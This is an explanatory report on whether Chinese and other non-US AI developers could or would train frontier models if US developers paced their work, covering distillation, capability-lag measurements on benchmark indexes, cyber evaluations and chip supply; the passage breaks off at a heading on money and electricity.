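# Would AI developers outside the United States train frontier models, or copy the leaders?

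## What is a frontier training run, and what is being disputed?

A frontier training run produces an AI model meant to be at least as capable as the best existing one. It is usually among the largest runs of its time, measured by the computing it uses. American companies train the most capable models. Chinese companies are the closest behind, trailing by "several months or more" according to Kyle Chan's written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. If the United States restricted its own largest runs, developers elsewhere might carry on and take the lead, or they might stall because part of their progress comes from copying American models.

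The question became pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the US developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower gains in capability. This is usually called pacing, which means developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, without necessarily stopping. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) described as a permitting process for work on advanced AI. This kind of law is an approval regime, under which a developer needs a government's permission before training or releasing a model above some threshold. Casar acknowledged that some people, including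 in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). They object because of what they believe foreign developers would do.

### How developers make a large model

A large model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training the model means adjusting these numbers.

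A model gets most of its general knowledge from pretraining. The developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. A pretraining run can take months.

The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. In post-training, the developer first trains it on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and a grader scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the recent improvement in reasoning comes from this stage, and a follower cannot easily copy it. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data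 on AI, argues in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that reasoning across many kinds of task typically requires large-scale trial and error by the model itself.

Before and during this process, developers also run experiments, which are smaller runs that test which data, network designs and training methods work, and whether they still work at a larger size. Most of the computing that AI developers pay for goes to experiments rather than the final run, according to Epoch AI. A follower that learns from someone else's paper which method works can skip some of these experiments. But MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with modest budgets, still use much more computing for experiments than for final runs, so copying has not freed them from experimenting.

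### Most compute or most capability

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that chips use for decimals. A common estimate of pretraining compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. One chip that sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second would need almost 8,000 years to do this, and 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months.

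A US Senate bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, uses the same threshold. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Such a threshold appeals to regulators because they can work out the size of a run in advance from the chips and hours involved, whereas nobody can test a model's capability before the model exists.

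Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Epoch AI estimated that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Its speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1 was ten times higher, yet DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks. Conversely, Epoch suspects that two of Musk's models, Grok 3 and Grok 4, were inefficient for their size. A list of the largest runs would therefore only partly match a list of the best models.

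In the dispute over foreign developers, "frontier" refers to capability, because the fear is of a foreign model better than any American one. The frontier therefore moves as the best models improve. If American developers stopped, it would stop moving, and a Chinese training run of ordinary size could become a frontier run a year later even if no one in China had changed plans.

### Leaders, followers and what passes between them

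The leader is the developer or country with the most capable models. A follower trains its own models but reaches each level of capability later, and its lag is the length of that delay. If an American model first reached some level in January and a Chinese one reached it in July, the lag is six months. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped today. It differs from the lag whenever the follower's speed depends partly on the leader.

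Spillover is any flow of knowledge or capability from leader to follower. It happens through published papers, staff who change employers, open-weight models, and sometimes theft. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters so that anyone can run or adapt them. The most disputed channel is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Just Security describes a "student" that learns to replicate the behaviour of a "teacher".

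### The two claims

Some people claim that developers abroad would train frontier models whatever the United States does. President Trump describes a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call quoted him in September 2026. Some critics of race talk accept part of this claim. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long, but accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

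The rival claim is that foreign developers mainly follow the leader, so their pace depends largely on the leader's. The essay *America First* presents a deliberately simplified version, in which American developers do the research that advances the frontier and Chinese developers distill the results into open-weight models. If so, "capability race" is a somewhat misleading phrase, because the Chinese side may be racing only to keep up.

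Much of the support for this second picture comes from people who want tougher American policy. The think tank CNAS (2026) warned that distillation gives China a reliable way to remain "an even faster follower". Anthropic attributes Chinese developers' closeness to the leaders to distillation and to loopholes in export controls, the rules that restrict the sale abroad of advanced chips, chip-making tools and AI technology. Anthropic has a stake in the answer because it sells the models that it accuses others of copying. This picture is also in tension with fears of losing the race to China, because if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, an American slowdown slows China too.

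The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (June 2026) denies that outputs from frontier models are the main driver of Chinese progress, or that progress would stop without them. It grants that these outputs make useful training data, especially when a developer adds them soon after pretraining or even midway through it.

### What each claim predicts if the leader stops

If the first claim is right, followers reach the old frontier at their usual speed, pass it and keep going. If the second is right, they slow down as they near it, because less and less remains to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics paper, fits both possibilities into one equation. Let *G* be the gap in capability, *a* the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* the share of the gap that spillover closes each month. Then

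$$\text{follower's speed} = a + \delta G$$

When the leader halts, *G* shrinks and the second term shrinks with it, until only *a* remains. Starting from a gap *G*<sub>0</sub>, and with *a* constant, the follower draws level after

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

Take a follower that is six months behind and has been keeping pace. The result depends almost entirely on how much of that pace came from the leader:

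| Share of the follower's progress from spillover | Months to reach the halted leader's level | Speed on arrival, compared with speed before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 100% |
| 50% | 8.3 | 50% |
| 80% | 12.1 | 20% |
| 95% | 18.9 | 5% |

In the top row the first claim is entirely true, and the bottom row comes close to the second. The rows between show how both can be partly true. At 80 percent, the follower passes the old frontier, as the first claim predicts, but it covers the first half of the gap in under four months, needs more than eight for the rest, and then continues at a fifth of its former speed. So a Chinese model overtaking a paused American one would do little to settle the dispute. The Chinese developer's speed over the last part of the gap would be better evidence.

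In this simple version, the last column also gives the slowest speed at which a leader can keep its lead. If none of the follower's progress depends on the leader, the leader cannot slow down at all without eventually losing its lead. If 80 percent of that progress depends on the leader, the leader could drop to a fifth of its speed and stay ahead, though its lead would still narrow.

These figures are illustrations, not measurements. Gan took a lag of six months and a catch-up time of about twelve months from the judgment of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards to a spillover share of about 81 percent. Because the 81 percent follows from those assumptions, it cannot serve as evidence that followers depend on the leader. With the same twelve-month catch-up time, the simple formula gives 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag.

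Growing compute also complicates the table. In Gan's fuller model, chips accumulate throughout, and a follower with as much compute as the leader closes a six-month lag in 4.4 months without relying on spillover, because it has more chips than the leader had when making the same progress. Gan also assumes a fixed path for the follower's own research, whereas a real government that saw its rival stop might spend more or ease off.

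### Ability, intention and dependence

Arguments about the two claims tend to merge three questions: whether a foreign developer could train at the frontier, whether it wants to, and how much its progress depends on the leader's. These questions need separate answers because the obstacles would change in different ways once the leader stopped. A shortage of chips would remain, but a developer that had lacked ambition might try for the lead if it suddenly came within reach. Dependence on the leader would have little effect at first and the most effect when the developer had nearly caught up.

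Some of the most quoted evidence on ability comes from Chinese developers. The Decoder reported that Justin Lin, as head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the odds of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent. Executives at the same conference in Beijing cited limited computing capacity and American export controls. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief scientist for AI, was more hopeful and thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. But both estimates assume that American companies keep advancing. If those companies stopped, a developer with poor odds of overtaking them at full speed might still be well able to reach the level they had attained.

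A developer could have the chips for a frontier run and still see no reason to pay for one, and its intentions are harder to judge than its access to chips. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in manufacturing, health care and government services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human abilities in every area. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* likewise describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow", with the country's best prospects in applications. A company's founders may not share their government's aims, though. The policy researcher Lennart Heim told Time that there are many interpretations of what companies and their governments are racing towards, including robots, the use of AI across the economy and human-like AI.

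Epoch AI separates three ways a developer with little compute can keep up: inventing better methods faster than the leader, replicating the leader's methods, and training on the outputs of the leader's models. Only the first gives the developer a chance to overtake the leader. The other two depend on the leader and mainly help the developer catch up, although catching up puts it in a better position to overtake the leader later.

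Heavy use of the leader's work is also weaker evidence of dependence than it looks. A developer may copy because copying is cheaper, even though its researchers could do more of the work themselves, more expensively. While the leader keeps advancing, outsiders cannot tell from the developer's behaviour whether it copies by choice or necessity. In remarks published by Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Cai Cuihong, a professor at the Shanghai university, describes Chinese catch-up as organised around closed American models. Cai argues that harsher measures from Washington would turn it into a contest organised around open-source models worldwide. Cai is arguing against such measures, and the forecast is untested. If Cai is right, though, a measurement of dependence taken today would overstate how much an American halt would slow Chinese developers.

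## Which countries and firms train at the frontier?

American firms have trained every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, which ranks models on an index of general capability. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to 1 September 2026, 18 models set a new high on that index. OpenAI trained 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. GPT-4 held first place for about a year, but Epoch AI found that no later model has led for much more than three months.

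Chinese firms come next. On 1 September 2026, 20 models scored 155 or more on the index, 17 of them American and three Chinese: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and a new version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Developers elsewhere, including France's Mistral, were well behind. But the American lead belonged mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic. The best models from Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI all scored slightly below Kimi K3.

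### How the Epoch index turns test scores into months

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. One benchmark cannot compare models across several years, because early models fail almost everything on a hard test and recent models solve almost everything on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore joins many benchmarks into a single scale. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, and the index assumes that

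$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how fast scores change around that point. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 140 should score 27 percent and a model at 150 should score 73 percent. Epoch's software finds the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best fit all the scores models have obtained, so a model need not have taken every test. Exam designers use the same approach, called item response theory, to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

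*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that the rankings broadly match users' experience, but that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them yet. Recent models' scores can therefore change as more results come in.

Epoch AI measures how many months Chinese models trail American ones by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding when the best American model last scored the same or lower. It counts two models within one point of each other as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

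DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3 came out on 16 April 2025 and scored 146.8. Because o3 scored more than one point higher, it had already moved the American frontier beyond DeepSeek's level, and the lag is the time between the two releases, about seven and a half months.

That figure is uncertain, because Epoch's error ranges for DeepSeek-V3.2 (141.0 to 147.2) and o3 (144.5 to 148.8) overlap. If DeepSeek's true score was at the top of its range, it had already matched o3, and the lag would be a little under four months, counted from GPT-5 in August 2025. If its score was at the bottom, it trailed even OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and the lag would be almost a year. Both extremes are unlikely, but a lag for a single model could easily be wrong by two months or more.

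Small revisions to Epoch AI's scores can change the estimated lag. By September 2026, Epoch had revised DeepSeek-V3.2 up to 146.5 and o3 to 147.1, which makes them equal under the one-point rule. The first American model more than one point ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 is now o3-pro, from June 2025, which reduces the lag to 5.7 months. Its lead is only 1.04 points, and if its score were 0.05 points lower, the lag would drop to under four months.

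Several models together give a steadier picture. Applying Epoch's rule to the September 2026 scores gives these lags for Chinese models that were the country's best when they appeared:

| Chinese model | Release | Score | American model that had moved clear of it | Lag in months | Points behind the leader at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3-pro | 5.7 | 6.6 |
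| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 | 5.2 |

Chinese developers stayed about five months behind while American developers progressed quickly. The gap in points grew until Kimi K3 narrowed it. The two columns differ because a lag in months depends on both the size of the gap and the leader's speed. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. Kimi K3's gap of 5.2 points is about four and a half months at the newer rate, but would have been more than ten months at the older one.

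Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 3 Pro appears in the table, is also hard to assign to one country. It is owned by the American company Alphabet but has its headquarters in London, and Epoch lists its models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Counting it as only British would take two of the 18 record-setting models away from the United States. The Chinese lag would hardly change. GLM-5.1's would fall from 4.6 months to 3.8, and the other four models' lags would stay the same. Ownership and location matter more for determining which government could stop a Gemini training run.

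### Training compute

Measured by compute, the gap between the countries is much wider, though the numbers are rougher. Epoch AI labels each estimate by how sure it is:

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | Index score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Speculative | 147.4 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Likely | 138.7 |
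| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Speculative | 150.0 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Likely | 125.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Speculative | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Likely | 145.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Confident | 138.5 |

On these figures, Grok 4 took about 140 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.1, and GPT-5 about 18 times as much. The figures for the small Chinese runs are the most reliable, because developers of open-weight models often publish the parameter and token counts used in the calculation. Epoch has no estimate for most leading American models, including o3, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The ratios between particular models are therefore uncertain, but the overall pattern is probably right, because only an error of more than tenfold would bring GPT-5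 down to DeepSeek's level.

Chinese developers got strong results from these small runs. Kimi K2 Thinking came out two and a half years after GPT-4, used about a fifth as much compute, and scored 19 points higher. DeepSeek-V3.1 matched Grok 3 six months later with about a hundredth of the compute, although Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its size. Better methods explain some of this, and training on the outputs of stronger models may also have helped.

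Only the two Grok models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold in the 2025 Senate bill. If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, the bill would not have covered the best American model of August 2025 or any Chinese model in the table.

### Why some comparisons show almost no gap

Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one. The figure compares ratings from Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers to their question. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. A 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points at ratings of about 1,500, which means people would choose the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

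This is a real finding about what users like, but the percentage means very little. The zero point of such ratings is arbitrary, so only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. The same is true of the Epoch index. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, the American leader when it came out, are 3.2 percent apart on it, and the same two scores correspond to a lag of more than four months. If Epoch had set its whole scale 100 points lower, the gap would be 8 percent. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record, but a gap of that size is compatible with a lag of several months.

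Arena voters also tend to ask things that both models can answer well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tests models on harder tasks and finds much larger differences. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined the results by a method similar to Epoch's (CAISI 2026). DeepSeek scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had come out a day earlier, scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale a 400-point gap means ten times the odds of solving a task, so these scores imply that GPT-5.5 would solve a task 93 percent of the time if DeepSeek solved it half the time.

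CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5 and therefore about eight months behind. Epoch also scores the two models almost equally, with DeepSeek at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150, but its rule would give a lag of six and a half months. Epoch counts from the date a better American model replaced GPT-5 at the top, while CAISI counts from GPT-5's release. Some of the disagreement between published lags comes only from this kind of difference in starting date.

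The results for individual benchmarks show where the gap is. These percentages come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model that the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released in June:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics, public) | 98 | 96 | 99 | 95 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions, public) | 91 | 90 | 96 | 93 |
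| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 75 | 74 | 81 | 90 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles, public) | 39 | 32 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench (rewriting software, unpublished) | 42 | 44 | 78 | 80 |

The first two tests are too easy to separate these models. Under Epoch's formula, two models scored at 157 and 162 would differ by 0.3 percentage points on a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.2, but by 24 points on one with the same slope and a difficulty of 160. Averaging many easy benchmarks therefore makes two models look nearly equal, even if one can do work that the other cannot.

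CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as equal overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it six months behind. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which put it only about four months behind. A country's lag therefore varies by ability, and it may be shorter than average in the abilities that governments worry about most.

### How close Kimi K3 came

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest American models, in Arena's tests of web-page coding. In Arena's general text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's flagship until June.

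Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lag American ones by six to eight months. He put the gap at a matter of weeks.

The most careful attempt to test this is *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026). It calculates the lag on two indexes, one from Epoch and one from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models for business users. For each index, scaling01 found the American models that scored just below and just above Kimi K3 and counted the months since they came out, then made a second estimate from trend lines through each country's best models.

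| Basis | Kimi K3's lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, neighbouring models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch index, neighbouring models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch index, trend lines | 6.1 |

The Epoch rows use a preliminary score of 155.5. Epoch later settled on 157.3, which leaves the lag at the lower end, 4.4 months.

The two indexes differ mostly because they use different tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which Kimi K3 does best, made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. That index also did not adjust for how hard each benchmark was. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. The Artificial Analysis figures are therefore the better guide to everyday usefulness, which might reasonably be all that a customer choosing a coding assistant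 cares about. General capability matters more for judging whether a Chinese developer could take over the frontier, and the Epoch figures are a better guide to that.

Government testers at Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was far behind the strongest models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. The most serious outcome was running the model's own code on the target, which the strongest models achieved in 20 of the 41 cases on average and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts and was clearly better than GLM-5.2,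 which averaged step 11.

The institutes called these results preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score comes from a single benchmark, but the score is consistent with earlier estimates. The Decoder reported that the British institute had previously put open-weight models four to seven months behind in this field, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Epoch AI found that, across all abilities, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

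### Tuning to benchmarks

Developers know which benchmarks reviewers will look at. They can train on similar problems, or try many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, so scores rise by more than the model's general ability. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected this of Kimi K3, calling it brittle in a way that "smells to me like 'benchmaxxing'" (*Import AI 465*, 2026). The blogger thezvi thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use and put it at least four months behind, most likely six (*On Kimi K3*). Both views are personal judgments, and Clark works for a competitor.

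On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier. It was about eight months behind on CAISI's benchmarks, which CAISI fixed before seeing any results and which included unpublished tests. A faulty set-up probably does not explain the difference, because CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science test. GLM-5.2 showed a similar pattern. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's unpublished PortBench.

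Part of what looks like tuning may be a real weakness in longer work. Chinese models also do badly on the hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive, even though those puzzles are public. Like PortBench, CTF-Archive requires long chains of actions, whereas the tests on which Chinese models look strongest mostly consist of short questions with short answers. Whatever the cause, the benchmarks in a developer's own announcement understate the lag. American developers choose flattering benchmarks as well, so a fair comparison requires an outsider to test both countries' models on the same unpublished tasks.

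Artificial Analysis (2026) moved in this direction in September, when it revised its index to include more questions or answers that developers cannot see.

### Models that American developers have not released

All these lags compare models that outsiders can test. American developers sometimes finish a model months before the public can use it. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. According to the blogger scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use a version of it from 24 February 2026, selected outside organisations got it on 7 April, and the public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, only on 9 June. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's score on the Epoch index at 161, with a range of 158 to 166.

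Counting hidden models changes Kimi K3's lag very little. GPT-5.4 Pro had publicly passed Kimi K3's level on 5 March. If the February version of Mythos Preview was already as good as the later one, Anthropic passed that level nine days earlier, and the lag grows from 4.4 months to 4.7. Hidden models matter much more for how far Chinese developers still have to go. From the trend in Chinese models, scaling01 projected that they would reach Mythos Preview's level around March 2027, 11 months after its limited release. This projection assumes that American firms keep publishing and selling better models, so it does not estimate how long catching up would take after a halt.

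The blogger also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models in July because of legal uncertainty over the models' hacking and weapons-related abilities, and thought GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 were probably finished. Seven weeks later, Claude Fable 5.1 led Artificial Analysis's revised index, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second and Meta third among developers. The earlier comparison of Kimi K3 with the leading models predated this change.

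In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A longer lag does not necessarily mean that Chinese developers have slowed down, because under Epoch's rule the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. Kimi K3's lag was 4.4 months at release and 5.9 months on 1 September. Without a stronger successor, it would have reached 8.8 months by the date of Ahmed's article.

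## Could Chinese developers get enough computing power for a frontier run?

A simple division gives the length of a training run:

$$\text{run time} = \frac{\text{training compute}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{speed of each chip} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into the training calculation. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4, would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips, each with a theoretical speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, at 40 percent utilisation. On 10,000 such chips it would take about four years, and the model would be obsolete before training ended.

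The chip in this example is roughly an H100, which the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Grok 4 was unusually large, and other strong models need far fewer chips:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 69 days | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 191 days | 19 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4 years | 145 days |

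The Kimi K3 estimate, from *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), covers only pretraining. Moonshot has not published how many tokens it used, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion. If that is about right, 10,000 H100s could have pretrained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model of July 2026, in ten weeks.

### Experiments and customers need chips too

Cunningham estimates that the final training run may take a fifth or less of the computing power used to develop a model. The rest goes to experiments and post-training. On that estimate, developing a model the size of Grok 4 would occupy 100,000 H100s for two years, or 200,000 for one.

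Developers also need chips to run finished models for customers (inference). OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A Chinese developer with the same split would need about 400,000 H100s. It could turn customers away for a year, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for the chips.

The leading American developers are well past that level. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so a newer chip counts as several and a weaker chip as a fraction.

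### How much China has, and who holds it

China has the use of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which added up chips from every source:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
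| Chips rented abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese models need for training and inference, came to nearly the same total, but ChinaTalk is confident in the number only to within an order of magnitude. For smuggled chips, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

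Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9 percent of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's analysis of customs records, China similarly received about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 and the United States received 72 percent, an American advantage of about seven to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the advantage at nine to one, and AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts it at roughly ten to one. By any of these figures, all the AI chips in China together have about as much computing power as OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

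The gap between individual developers is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. One likely reason is that much American computing power is used for other purposes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers, all American-owned, together used less than half of the world's supply. If Parrack's ratio held at the end of 2025, a leading Chinese laboratory would have had 340,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, around the 400,000 needed for a programme the size of Grok 4's.

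Chinese start-ups have much less computing power. In a leaked transcript that Cunningham analysed, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. He equated these to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips and still appears to reserve them for its most important training runs.

### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

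Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so together they would provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents expected from Nvidia. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei produces 1 to 2 percent as much computing power as the United States.

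Memory mainly limits the number of chips Huawei can make. A leading AI chip has stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, Epoch expects about 240,000 to contain Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will have slower memory, and Huawei designed them for processing users' prompts rather than for training.

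Huawei's chips also reach a smaller share of their rated speed in training than Nvidia's do. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the rated speed of an Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best chip of 2026, but does eight to ten times as much training work. Immature software is part of the problem. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site.

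Since then, Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has trained a large model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Cunningham estimates that the run used about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP over 33 days and finds Meituan's account technically plausible. But Meituan has not disclosed the run's length or chip utilisation, and LongCat performs well below the frontier.

Cunningham calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pretrain a model of Kimi K3's size in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, while 50,000 GB300s could do it in about five days. On the same assumptions, a larger run, the size of Grok 4's, would take 100,000 Ascend 950DTs about 17 months. Finishing it in 145 days would take about 350,000 of them, slightly more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The number needed in practice would probably be higher, because utilisation tends to fall as clusters grow.

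One Chinese site may already be large enough to complete this run, though slowly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. If Colossus 2 has reached its planned 1.4 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 100,000. A run of Grok 4's size would then take 8 to 13 months there, depending on which Huawei chips the site contains.

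### Money and electricity

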